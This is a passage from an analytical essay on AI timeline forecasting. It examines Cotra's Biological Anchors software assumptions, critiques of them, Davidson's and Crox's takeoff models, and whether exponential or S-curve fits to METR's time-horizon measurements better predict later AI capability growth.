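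The distribution combines six anchors. The lifetime anchor sets R near the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor uses the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that the average ancestor's brain did about as much as a nematode's. Three neural-network anchors start from a model that takes roughly as much computation to run as the brain. They differ in their horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Short horizons range from a second to about 15 minutes, medium ones to about twelve days, and long ones to about thirty years. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave the three neural-network anchors a combined weight of 65% and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six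 anchors were far too low.

In the model, the price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Spending on the largest training run is $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With these inputs, the computation needed to train transformative AI has about an 8% chance of becoming affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

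### Rates and ceilings for software

Cotra set a halving time for each anchor's requirement, which is equivalent to a doubling time for software efficiency. All six are longer than sixteen months. Cotra also capped the total improvement for each anchor between 2020 and 2100. The last column below divides one assumption by the other.

| Anchor | Median operations needed in 2020 | Halving time | Room for improvement | Time until the room runs out |
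|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 23 years |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 2 OOM | 20 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 3 OOM | 30 years |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 3 OOM | 20 years |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 4 OOM | 27 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 5 OOM | 33 years |

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Scott Alexander, 2026) reprints the passage in which Cotra gives several reasons for choosing slower rates than Hernandez and Brown's. Image recognition and linear programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks, so large groups of researchers can work directly on improving the scores. Nobody can do that for a transformative model before one exists, so progress towards it has to be a by-product of other work. Such a model might also require advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language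 and movement, before its total requirement halves. Cotra also relied on a colleague's reading of Grace's older study, which put halving times between 13 and 36 months. Cotra had no formula for the adjustment, and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that software was the part of the forecasting model that had received the least time.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes the reason for treating the anchors differently. If the requirement is already low, as under the lifetime anchor, current methods must be fairly good, and further improvements should be fewer and harder to find. A very high requirement suggests that current methods waste a lot of computation. The software assumptions therefore narrow the gap between the anchors' medians from 13 OOM in 2020 to about 10 OOM in 2100.

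The rate and the ceiling are separate inputs, and how growth behaves near the ceiling matters little here. A logistic curve and an exponential that stops abruptly at the same ceiling never differ by more than a factor of two, or one halving. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in R, so the rest of this section uses the abrupt stop, which is easier to calculate.

### Changing the rate without the ceiling

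A ceiling of two orders of magnitude allows 6.6 halvings of the compute requirement. These would take about twenty years at three years per halving, about nine years at Hernandez and Brown's estimate of sixteen months, and 4.4 years at the later estimate of eight months for language models. A forecaster who adopts a faster rate without raising the ceiling is therefore also predicting that software progress will stop much sooner.

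Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, efficiency would grow 729-fold in six years, or almost 3 OOM. Both 2-OOM allowances would have run out after just over four years, and the 3-OOM allowances would be nearly used up by now. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, six years would give 4.7 OOM and use up every allowance except the evolution anchor's.

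This comparison assumes that gains measured on the tasks of today's leading models reduce the requirement for a transformative model by the same factor. Cotra doubted this, and nobody has measured the reduction for a transformative model. The comparison also relies on a single doubling time for all levels of ability. Erdil and Besiroglu's method produces one by, in effect, averaging over performance thresholds, but *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the method needs a lot of data and a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

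Growing training budgets may also inflate the threefold figure. At the thirteen-month doubling time that Patel and Han found for a small fixed budget, six years give only 1.7 OOM, slightly below even the lowest ceiling. Later data therefore suggest that the 2-OOM ceilings are too low for the tasks that leading developers work on, but do not refute them as claims about transformative AI.

The ceiling also determines how much a faster rate changes the forecast. In the model, $1 billion buys about 4 × 10^26 operations in 2025. The median requirement under the medium-horizon anchor is 75 million times as large, a gap of 26 doublings. Falling computation prices and rising spending together close the gap by 0.9 doublings a year, and software progress at Cotra's rate closes it by another 0.5, so closing it takes about nineteen years. The next table repeats this calculation for other software assumptions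 and for the short-horizon anchor, where the gap is 14.6 doublings. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that software in 2025 is still at its 2020 level, and it ignores the limit on spending. Including that limit would add less than a year to the longest times.

| Halving time for software | Ceiling | Years after 2025, short horizon | Years after 2025, medium horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's (3 years and 2 years) | Cotra's | 11.9 | 18.7 |
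| 16 months | Cotra's | 8.9 | 18.0 |
| 8 months | Cotra's | 8.9 | 18.0 |
| 16 months | none | 8.9 | 15.9 |
| 8 months | none | 6.1 | 10.9 |

For the medium-horizon anchor, tripling the rate of software progress brings the date forward by less than a year if the ceiling stays in place. Software can contribute at most ten doublings, and at Cotra's rate it has contributed more than nine by the time the gap closes. A faster rate delivers the same ten doublings earlier, but cheaper chips and bigger budgets still have to supply the other sixteen. Without the ceiling, tripling the rate brings the date forward by almost eight years. For the short-horizon anchor, a sixteen-month halving time brings the date forward by three years with or without the ceiling, and shortening it to eight months brings the date further forward only if the ceiling is removed.

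In 2022, the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, about several quantities that correspond to Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar put their median answers into the model. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about software, expecting the computation needed for image recognition to halve every 1.6 years. But they also expected computing prices to take 4.1 years to halve and spending on the largest training run to take 8.4 years to double. Together, these answers moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090.

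Hadshar then lengthened the software halving time to 2.7 years, to copy Cotra's adjustment for narrow tasks, and found that the results hardly changed. The ceilings probably explain this. Software progress reaches a 3-OOM ceiling after sixteen years at the faster rate and twenty-seven at the slower one, both long before 2090.

### Criticism at the time

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky objected to treating software progress as a smooth reduction in the computation needed for a given result. Cotra's rate, projected backwards, implies that software had become roughly 50 times as efficient since the years before deep learning. If so, researchers with the older methods and 50 times the computation should be able to reproduce any result of 2021, which Yudkowsky found absurd. He argued that new kinds of method arrive unpredictably and make things possible that no practical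 amount of computation would have achieved before.

Gundlach and colleagues found that gains depend on scale, so no single discount on computation can describe them, which partly supports this objection. But Alexander judges that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has occurred since 2020, and that progress has remained measurable in effective compute.

In a dialogue in Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy replies that the model already includes software progress and is not very sensitive to it, as anyone can check by entering a much higher rate. The table above suggests that this reply is right about the arithmetic but is a poor defence of the forecast. The model is insensitive to the software rate largely because Cotra also limited total software progress, and she had even less evidence for the limits than for the rates. A critic who wanted to test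 faster software progress had to change both the rate and the limit.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy also responded. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he wrote that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how people will develop transformative AI. Cotra had allowed for other routes. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra thought the model underestimated the probability of transformative AI by distant dates, because researchers would probably have found a way by then that did not rely on scaling up 2020 methods.

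The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole model amounted to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. This criticism has some merit, since hardware prices and spending close almost two thirds of the gap in the medium-horizon example. Nostalgebraist added in passing that the software forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and deserved even more skepticism. Alexander thinks this aside turned out to be the more important criticism.

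Other critics accepted the framework and changed the inputs. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that language models were improving faster than image classifiers, and that Cotra had left out improvements in supporting software, such as compilers, and the help AI would give its own developers. Hobbhahn used a software doubling time of 1.3 to 1.6 years and got a median of 2036, but also lowered the computation needed relative to the brain and reweighted the anchors. With Cotra's ceilings in place, the software change alone would probably account for only a few of the sixteen years between the two medians.

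Hobbhahn also criticised the use of fixed values for the rates. Cotra used a distribution for R that spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude, but single numbers for prices, spending and software, so the result did not reflect uncertainty about those trends. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) had made the same point earlier that year. It predicted slower hardware progress and suggested that some of the same caution might apply to software, so its corrected forecast was later as well as wider. A reader replied that a wider distribution should also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. That reply has held up better than the caution about software. In the table, uncertainty between a two-year and an eight-month halving time makes a difference of almost eight years at the medium-horizon anchor, if the ceiling is also uncertain.

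### Davidson's model and Crox's recalculation

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a larger model that built on Biological Anchors and included the effect of AI on research.

Davidson kept a requirement measured in effective compute but made it gradual, so that AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy as effective compute grows. In the central case, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes 2 OOM of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another 4. AI systems that can do research tasks speed up progress in chips and software, so AI becomes able to do the next tasks sooner. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander's summary of the model, the step from 20% to 100% takes about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within a year.

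This model calculates the software rate from the growth of research effort and the returns to that effort, r, instead of taking the rate as an input. Davidson set r at 1.25, so each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. With his figures for the growth of effort, efficiency at first improved by only about 30% a year, a doubling time of more than two and a half years, which is within Cotra's range. Alexander reports that adding the research feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

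In February 2025 John Crox recalculated the model with Epoch AI's newer data. Physical computation for training was growing four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year, compared with roughly 2.5-fold in Davidson's version. To get threefold software growth, Crox left r at 1.25 and made research effort grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. Keeping Davidson's original growth in effort would have required an r of about six to match that pace, and research by AI systems would then have accelerated far more sharply after automation.

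The new growth rates were one of two changes Crox made to the interactive version of Davidson's model. That version originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040, and the new growth rates alone brought this forward to late 2034. Crox also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. This implied that full automation was closer than Davidson thought, so Crox cut the requirement from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, measured with the methods of 2022. The second change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. After allowing for limits on spending and for other scenarios, Crox arrived at a mean of 2030, with a range from 2026 to 2035.

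The more influential of the two changes is also the less certain, because its 2.5% figure is a rough judgement based on a few tests and interviews. Crox acknowledged that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would shift the prediction substantially.

Alexander gives the software rate a larger role, writing that Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on chip prices and willingness to spend but assumed that software would improve by about 30% a year when the actual figure was 200%. In Alexander's view, correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast "very close" to current expectations. Crox's figures do not support this. Faster growth in software and physical computation combined accounts for about six years of the shift in Davidson's model, and the software rate accounts for only part of that. In Cotra's model, the ceilings would have cancelled much of the correction's effect unless they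 had also been raised.

Alexander has a good explanation for why the software estimate was too low. By 2020, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already made the improvements that took little effort, while tasks at the frontier still had a lot of room for improvement. Cotra adjusted in the other direction because narrow benchmarks are easier to optimise for. Both effects are plausible, but the first seems to have been stronger for language models. Hernandez and Brown's six-month figure for machine translation was a hint of this.

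Research feedback also changed the shape of the software curve. In Crox's central run, software efficiency rises by 6 or 7 OOM in the two years around full automation, which is more than Cotra allowed for any anchor over eighty years. Most of that rise comes after full automation, so Crox estimates that the feedback changes the arrival date by only one or two years. That date depends mainly on the size of the requirement and on how fast effective compute grows beforehand. How far software improves afterwards depends on r and on the ceiling, and neither Cotra's report nor Crox's recalculation offers much evidence about the ceiling.

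## METR's time-horizon trend: exponential and S-curve fits to the same data

Cotra and Davidson had to guess how far software could still improve, because nobody had seen progress approach a ceiling. Since March 2025, forecasters have been able to look for a ceiling in METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Horizons grow with computation as well as with better software, so they do not measure software efficiency alone. Researchers have fitted both exponentials and S-curves to them, and enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts.

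### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script among four files, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. For most tasks, METR measured length as the average time skilled professionals took when they succeeded. Researchers estimated the length of the other 21. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.

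For every model, METR fitted the equation

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half, so h is the time horizon. This S-curve describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its shape is not evidence about whether h levels off across successive models.

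GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. METR plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for 12 leading models and drew a straight line through the points. The line's slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. Requiring models to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time makes their horizons four to six times shorter but barely changes the doubling time, which is then 204 days.

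METR trusts the trend line's slope more than any single model's horizon. If its tasks are easy for AI relative to their length, they raise every model's horizon, which shifts the line up without changing its slope. The slope also affects forecasts much more than the starting horizon does. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate, for example, from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to one month of work (167 hours). Halving the starting horizon delays the date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years. Their central forecast for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or possibly 2027 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

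### The choice of an exponential

With only two parameters, the exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in METR's data. A straight line and a hyperbola both fitted badly. Kwa and colleagues considered curves with more parameters but thought that 12 models were too few to support them. A double exponential, for example, includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, so it would fit at least as well even if the true trend were an ordinary exponential. They also rejected the logistic curve because the trend showed no sign of levelling off, which they wrote made it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

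That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is far away. Kwa and colleagues discussed possible changes in the trend separately and qualitatively. They thought limits on computation would probably slow it somewhat and that automated AI research would speed it up. Training models to take many steps towards a goal could also speed it up, or the trend could slow if the gains of 2024 and 2025 were a one-time boost from that training.

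The trend has steepened so far. ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated separate doubling times for 2024 and the first part of 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January 2026 METR revised its task set, adding longer tasks and dropping flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on that revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported almost exactly the same pace in METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

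| Source | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| Kwa and colleagues, without the shortest tasks | 2023–2025 | 172 days (5.7 months) |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | about 185 days (6.1 months) |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025, to August | about 135 days (4.4 months) |
| *METR Time Horizons* | since 2024 | about 3.6 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | to November 2026 | 3.6 months |

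*METR Time Horizons* also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and would have to slow that expansion once it took up a sizeable share of their computation. Growth had not clearly slowed by November 2026, although a doubling time fitted over a long period would barely change if growth slowed only in the last few months.

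The slope also changes little when uncertainty in the human task times is taken into account. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled professionals for the harder tasks, which might affect the slope as well.

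### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

In February 2026 Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged the exponential in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025, and fitted

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is a model's release date and γ is the ceiling. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. If that were right, horizons were already growing more slowly in absolute terms, and the ceiling was only one doubling above the level of that June.

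Ge and colleagues compared this curve with METR's exponential and three other models by the average squared difference between the predicted and measured horizons.

| Curve | What the fit tries to match | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | Horizons | 27 |
| Two S-curves, multiplied | Successes on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Two flexible curves, multiplied | Successes on individual tasks | 512 |
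| Two exponentials, multiplied | Successes on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The exponential's error appears to be twelve times the S-curve's. These errors make sense only in squared minutes, because the horizons at the end of the series are around two hours. The S-curve therefore typically misses by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

Measured this way, almost all of the error comes from the newest models. Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes when the true value is two seconds. It is wrong by a factor of 150, but the squared error is only 25. A curve that misses GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes by just 10% has a squared error of almost 190. In METR's fit to logarithms, the first error is enormous and the second is trivial. That fit follows the whole series from 2019 but loses some accuracy in minutes on the latest models, so it does badly in a comparison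 that hardly counts the early years.

The last row of the table also suggests that the scores reflect the fitting method more than the shape of the curve. A product of two exponentials can reproduce METR's single exponential almost exactly if the second factor stays close to 1. If both had been fitted to minimise the same error, the product's error could not have been noticeably larger. It is more than eight times as large because the product was fitted to a different target. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason and because their models have more parameters and every curve is scored on the data used to fit it.

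They also report that when METR tried an S-curve, it found an inflection far in the future. A fit to logarithms would be expected to give that result, because the logarithms lie close to a straight line and the last few models have no extra weight. A fit to minutes, by contrast, depends heavily on a handful of models, and only three of the 15 came out after its supposed inflection.

### The implied ceiling and later models

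Because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, the ceiling is easy to estimate. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's horizons for the models on either side of the date: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 in July and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August. Interpolation gives about 1 hour 43 minutes on 6 June, and doubling it gives a ceiling of about three and a half hours. (With METR's later figure of 110 minutes for o3, the ceiling would be about a quarter of an hour higher.)

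A model had already passed this ceiling when Ge and colleagues released their paper, dated 9 February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that in mid-January the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, warns against taking that number literally, because METR had few very long tasks and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound, however, is well above the ceiling of three and a half hours.

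By November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours, as Kinniment and colleagues report, which is nearly eight times the ceiling. This figure comes from a different set of tasks than the original calculation. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones as models improved. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and more open-ended ones.

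The change of tasks makes the exact ratio unreliable, but the S-curve's ceiling of three and a half hours is probably still too low. If the 27-hour estimate were too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the horizon would still be almost 12 hours. The old tasks were also long enough to test that ceiling, even if they were too short to measure a 12-hour horizon accurately.

METR's first exponential also gave too low a prediction, though it missed by less. Extending the 207-day doubling time from GPT-5's horizon gives about 11 hours for November 2026, and the measured value was about two and a half times that. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 60% range from 15 to 40. By March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative, but the November measurement, which used harder tasks, was close to the original median.

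Progress on work that is harder to score may follow a different curve. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR also had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers, on which reinforcement learning works best.

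In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives Ge and colleagues first place in a mock hall of fame for people who saw an S-curve too early. This is a fair judgement of their curve, but they did not offer it as a forecast. Their stated goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, a later version written as a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, repeats this goal, but its subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", is a much stronger claim than the paper makes. Their call for better ways to test forecasts doesn't depend on the S-curve being right, but the curve is a poor example of a plausible alternative, since a model had passed the curve's ceiling before they published it.

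### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues had a second model, with a better explanation of why an apparently exponential trend might stop. They split a model's ability into what it can do without reasoning and what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × T)

B is base ability and T is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Each follows its own S-curve. In the fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the release of the first reasoning model, o1-preview, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Base ability had grown through larger models and more data until further scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the trend going.

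This version gives almost the same forecast as METR's original exponential until about July 2026, then flattens and falls below it. It therefore fit new measurements for longer than the single S-curve did, but it too was below the November measurement. The exponential itself reaches only about 11 hours by November.

A defender of the model could reply that another breakthrough since February has added a third S-curve. Ge and colleagues say that forecasting comes down to whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that they cannot tell from their data. That seems right, but it makes the general idea very hard to test, because any continued growth is compatible with a new S-curve that nobody had identified in advance.

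They also prove a theorem about products of this kind. Take k identical S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time and the spacing α is at least 2. The percentage growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Each factor grows at a rate close to 1 well before its inflection and close to 0 well after it, so the growth rate of f is roughly the number of S-curves that have not yet flattened. With three factors and wide spacing, it goes from 3 to 2 to 1 and then to nearly zero.

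The theorem makes this precise with upper and lower bounds. Before time zero, f is within a factor of five of a pure exponential, e^(kx) times a constant. Between the first and last inflections it is roughly

f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

and after the last inflection it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential progress that continues until the final inflection, with a base that shrinks along the way.

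In this product the growth rate can only fall, but METR's trend has sped up, so the theorem does not describe it well. The fitted model can speed up because its reasoning factor, 1 + γ₂T, adds no growth until reasoning models exist, then adds a burst, and then adds none again. In the theorem, every factor contributes to growth from the beginning, so reasoning would have been improving models at its full rate before reasoning models existed. The theorem shows that staggered S-curves can look exponential for a while, but the slowdown it predicts is gradual and should be visible well before growth ends.

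### S-curves added together

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, had earlier described AI's history as several S-curves added together, one for each wave of research:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ. Their fit puts the midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. They consider a wave finished about two standard deviations after its midpoint. The third wave has a width of 4.33 years, which makes one standard deviation 7.9 years, so they put its end in 2040. A fit to the number of AI papers on a preprint server gives a midpoint in late 2024 and an end around 2036. They conclude that the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another, and that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

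They measured the cumulative number of notable AI systems. That number could level off because a few companies were building fewer but much more capable systems, so even a perfect forecast of it would not show when capabilities will stop growing.

The fit is also weak evidence for the ceiling. The three-wave curve explains 99.96% of the variation, compared with 94.5% for an exponential, and still does far better after a penalty for its extra parameters. But a formula from the study of financial bubbles, in which growth speeds up towards a critical date, does almost as well after the same penalty, scoring 168.9 against the three-wave curve's 168.6 (lower is better). These data therefore can't show whether growth is about to slow or is still accelerating.

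Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to the systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two. The third-wave ceilings for these groups add up to about 1,190 systems, while the fit to the total gives 1,665. The groups' midpoints all fall between 2017 and 2022, but the total's midpoint is in 2024. An S-curve grows fastest at its midpoint, so the sum of the groups' curves cannot grow fastest after 2022. Systems outside the three groups might explain some of the difference, but more likely the data, which end in 2023, did not determine the ceilings or midpoints very well.

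### Four curves that fit equally well

The most careful comparison on METR's own data is a LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions, giving each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, but also varies between tasks of the same length. The post then fits four curves to the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon, while the quadratic and the fitted power law mean faster-than-exponential growth.

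All four predicted left-out observations about equally well. Their forecasts, however, were far apart.

| Growth in ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling give dates within ten months of each other for a one-month horizon, but their dates differ by two and a half years for a 125-year horizon, a threshold that matters in some forecasts with faster-than-exponential growth. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from METR's November 2026 figure of 27 hours, they would reach one month in about September 2027, earlier than all three averages. The one-month date therefore depends far more on whether the curve has a ceiling than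 on whether growth is exponential or faster.

Conclusions from the same data seem to depend on which curves are allowed. Within the power-law family, which includes both slowing and accelerating curves, the author ruled out growth slower than exponential. Yet the S-curve, which slows down, fitted about as well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data hardly changed the initial assumption about that date.

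Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the comparison used only the newer data, and that some of the curves would probably fit badly over the whole period since 2019. Kwa expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best. The author refitted all four curves with the older models included, and their scores were even closer together. But the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, put a visible bend in the data that a single smooth curve fit poorly.

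The post also claimed that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long because they ignored differences between tasks of the same length. Kwa answered that METR's method includes all tasks of a given length, so it already reflects much of that variation, and the author withdrew this part of the explanation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates.

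This dispute is about the level of the horizon, and how much the level matters depends on the curve. In the author's calculations, switching from tasks of average difficulty to randomly chosen tasks of the same length delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months on the exponential but 11 months on the quadratic, because faster growth makes up for a low starting point sooner.

### Tests on later data

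Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted them to the early part of each series, measured how well they predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a better test than comparing how curves fit old data, which favours flexible ones, or leaving out scattered observations, which does not test forecasts.

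Epoch AI applied this to four measures: the logarithm of METR's horizon, Epoch's own index of many benchmarks, a mathematics index, and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. Reasoning models made an initial jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line worked best, though the series included only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

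For METR's horizons, two straight lines on the logarithmic scale mean two exponentials, the second one steeper. This is very close to Ge and colleagues' explanation, which also treats reasoning as a new source of progress added to an older one. But Ge and colleagues assume that the new source will level off, while Epoch AI's lines continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's test is evidence against a constant growth rate since 2023, but it could not directly show whether progress will level off because none of the eight curves had a ceiling. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not determine the current rate either.

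Acceleration also depends on the scale used to measure progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly increased between two and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

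Leading models had horizons in the flat part of this range in 2023 and most of 2024. Horizon growth in that period probably overstates how much the models were improving, and the faster growth since then understates how much their improvement has accelerated. If models had improved at a steady rate on Fithian's scale of difficulty, METR's exponential trend would have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes, and a forecaster might have taken the slowdown for the start of a plateau.

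*general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this problem affects all benchmarks. Scores can show which of two models is better, but not how many times better, so they cannot show whether capability in general is accelerating. The argument is right about a general scale of capability, but a forecast of when AI can do a month-long software task avoids much of the problem, because hours of human work are meaningful whatever scale is used for the curve.

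### Expecting a trend to last as long as it already has

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, and asks when we should expect it to. He recommends understanding the process behind a trend if possible. For people who think they know nothing about that process, he proposes Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, the AI trend, counted from 2019, would last another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending in less than two years from now.

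The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life. If it has lasted a years so far, the probability that it lasts more than another s years is

a / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 7/9, which leaves a 22% chance of an earlier end. The probability falls to one half when s = a, so the median is seven years. This distribution has no finite average, although Alexander also calls seven years an average.

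The result depends heavily on when the trend started. Alexander says we should count from the last time the trend changed shape. On Epoch AI's evidence, that was the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. In November 2026 the faster trend was just over two years old, which puts the chance of a change within the next two years at almost one half. Counting from 2019 gives about one fifth. Both are reasonable uses of the rule, but they estimate the chances of different changes, since the end of the faster trend might mean only a return to the older, slower exponential.

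A change of shape can also be an acceleration, and the only clear change in METR's series so far was one. For someone with no other information, the chance of a plateau within two years is therefore lower than either figure.

Alexander supports the rule with cases in which experts kept predicting a slowdown that didn't come. The United Nations repeatedly forecast that falling birth rates would level off, and official forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off. He chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. His example of a trend that did stop is the airspeed record. Propellers, jets and later engines each followed their own S-curve, until the last reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

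An S-curve fitted to the speeds of propeller aircraft could have given the right ceiling for propellers and still been badly wrong for aircraft in general. Forecasting the final ceiling would have required knowing what other engines were possible and whether anyone would pay for them. For AI, a forecaster would need evidence about computing budgets, the room left for improvement in reinforcement learning, and the returns to research. Some of this evidence is available, so Lindy's Law is better as a starting point than as a forecast.

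### How close a ceiling must be before it is visible

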